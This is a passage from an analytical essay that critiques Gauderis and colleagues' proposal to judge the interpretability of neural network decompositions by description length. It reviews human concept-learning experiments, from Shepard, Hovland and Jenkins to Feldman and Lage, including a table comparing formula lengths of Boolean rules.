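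Gauderis and colleagues apply the criterion without measuring L_int by appealing to a conjecture they call the weak principle of explanatory optimism, which is roughly that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system if its implicit knowledge isn't too complex. The intuition is that a network and a person who solve the same problem often rely on the same regularities. Lossy compression removes everything else, so what remains should be understandable.

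They build this optimism into the code by giving short codewords to models they expect to be interpretable, such as sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical ones. If the code is comonotonic, meaning that it ranks models in the same order as interpretation difficulty does, every compressive change satisfies the parsimony criterion. This follows because a compressive change lowers L_rep, and under a comonotonic code L_int doesn't rise when L_rep falls. The increase on the right side of the criterion is therefore zero or negative, and the decrease on the left is at least as large.

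The guarantee is valid, but it assumes that the code is comonotonic, and anyone who doubts that shorter descriptions are easier to interpret will doubt this of any particular code. The condition is also strict. As Gauderis and colleagues write it, two models with the same L_rep must have exactly the same L_int, so two dictionaries from different training seeds with equal lengths but quite different features would have to be equally hard to interpret. To check the condition, researchers would have to measure how hard many models are to interpret, which is the measurement the code was supposed to replace.

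Gauderis and colleagues state that their formal results don't assume explanatory optimism, and they acknowledge that the simple code in their example isn't comonotonic. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the example, and their claim that separating animals from colours doesn't make the parts harder to interpret is a plausible judgement. They also argue that if a model has no simpler interpretation, a comonotonic code will fail to compress it, which would alert the researcher. But if the researcher wrongly assumed that a code was comonotonic, it could compress the model very well into parts that nobody understands, and the researcher would get no such warning.

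A weaker version could still be useful. Researchers could collect ratings for a sample of decompositions, fit a code to those ratings, and test whether it predicts the ratings of new decompositions. Even a code that ranked most pairs of decompositions correctly would save a lot of human work.

A diagram can also have too many parts, even if each one is simple. Gauderis and colleagues respond with a theorem that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is compositionally sparse, meaning that it can be built from a polynomially growing number of functions that each depend on only a few variables. The theorem is a weak reason for optimism, because it applies equally to functions that people can follow and to those that they can't. Polynomial growth also allows for billions of parts.

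Gauderis and colleagues did not test human readers' understanding of short descriptions. They cite practical experience that compression often gives interpretable results, but the benchmark evidence for sparse autoencoders is mixed. They also acknowledge that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computation and so are poor models of human understanding.

### Experiments with people

Psychologists have tested a related idea on very small concepts. Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961) had people sort objects that differed in three ways, such as colour, shape and size, into two groups of four. People most easily learned a rule about a single property. They had the most trouble with a rule that depended on whether an object had an odd or even number of certain features.

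Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning*, extended this to 41 logically distinct types of concept. He measured each type's complexity as the length of its shortest equivalent formula, and reported that difficulty rose in direct proportion to it. This is the closest experimental support for the claim that people find shorter descriptions easier.

The result depends on which formulas are allowed. The table gives the number of letters in the shortest formula for each of four classic rules, first using only "and", "or" and "not", and then also allowing "one or the other but not both".

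| Rule for belonging to the group | Letters with "and", "or", "not" | Letters with the extra connective | Difficulty in the 1961 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 | Easiest |
| Red or square, but not both | 4 | 2 | Second easiest |
| At least two of red, square and large | 5 | More than 3 | Intermediate |
| An odd number of red, square and large | 10 | 3 | Hardest |

In the first language, ranking the rules by length gives the same order as ranking them by difficulty. The second language has an extra connective, which makes the hardest rule shorter than the intermediate one. That connective is ordinary logic, and the only reason to leave it out is that length then better matches how difficult people find the rules. The first language is a small example of a comonotonic code, which researchers can find here because they have measured the difficulty of the concepts.

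Vigo (2006) later objected that Feldman hadn't always used the shortest formulas. Kurtz and colleagues (2013) found that the advantage of the second rule over the third isn't reliable and depends on factors such as the instructions. Together, these criticisms make a simple proportional law doubtful even for concepts with three or four properties, though neither shows that length is irrelevant.

Reading an explanation is also a different task from learning a concept from examples. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage and colleagues (2019) gave people sets of logical rules that varied in complexity. Participants had to work out what the rules recommended, check a suggested answer, or decide whether a change to the input would alter the answer. Newly defined concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did, and the pattern was similar across tasks and subject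 areas.

A bit count tends to favour the opposite choice. If four rules share a condition with five terms, writing it out each time takes 20 terms. Defining a name for the condition and using it four times takes ten. The sender saves half the terms, but the reader has to learn a new concept. Similarly, a reader must learn what each SAE feature responds to before using it, and a dictionary may contain 25,000 features.

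Some evidence also suggests that people compress less than they could. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) compared human categories with groupings derived from language models' representations. The models' groupings were more efficient in information-theoretic terms, but the human categories kept finer distinctions of meaning. People may need those distinctions for purposes the compression measure doesn't include.

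None of these experiments tested people on features, weight components or circuits from a neural network. With four on-off properties there are only 16 possible objects, so researchers can search for the shortest formula and test people on every object. They can do neither with 25,000 features, and a reader sees only a tiny sample of the cases. The experiments make it reasonable to expect that length matters to readers of such explanations, but they are not evidence that bits under a code designed for rounded coefficients will rank the explanations by how difficult people find them.
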